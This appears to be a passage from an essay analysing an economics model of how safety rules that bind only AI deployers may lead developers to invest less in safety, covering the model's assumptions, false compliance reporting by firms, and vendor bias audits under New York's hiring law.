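Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari found that weak rules that applied only to deployers backfired in a wide range of settings, but the result depends on several assumptions. The developer must know the rule before it decides how much to invest, and both companies must care only about profit. The deployer must also be able to replace the developer's safety work with its own, which is sometimes unrealistic. A toymaker can add a filter to a chatbot but may lack the skill to make up for a model whose safeguards weaken in long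 conversations. A developer that neglected those safeguards would soon lose customers who had to meet the rule.

A developer with many kinds of customers has another reason not to withdraw. If a safety rule applies only to its hospital customers, the developer still needs a reasonably safe model to sell to shops and schools. The temptation to withdraw is greater when one rule covers most of its market.

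The most important assumption here is that penalties are strict enough to make everyone comply. In the example, a deployer required to supply 18 units earns $36 if it obeys, but $100 if it supplies only ten and falsely reports 18. Because the developer has already withdrawn, the product then has ten units of safety, half as many as without the rule. The paper's model does not include false reporting, but this extension shows that formal compliance could make the problem considerably worse.

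The same temptation could arise when a developer writes the rule itself. A developer that requires deployers to filter output and review advice might spend less on making its AI refuse dangerous requests, especially if its contract makes the deployer responsible for whatever goes wrong. The model covers only rules set by a regulator, and it is not evidence that any developer has behaved this way.

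Some vendors commissioned bias audits of their hiring software even though New York's law binds only employers. This is weak evidence against such a withdrawal, because an audit does not necessarily make a tool fairer and nobody measured how much vendors spent on fairness before the law. To test the prediction, researchers would need to track what developers spend on safety, or how safe their unmodified models are, before and after a rule for deployers takes effect.
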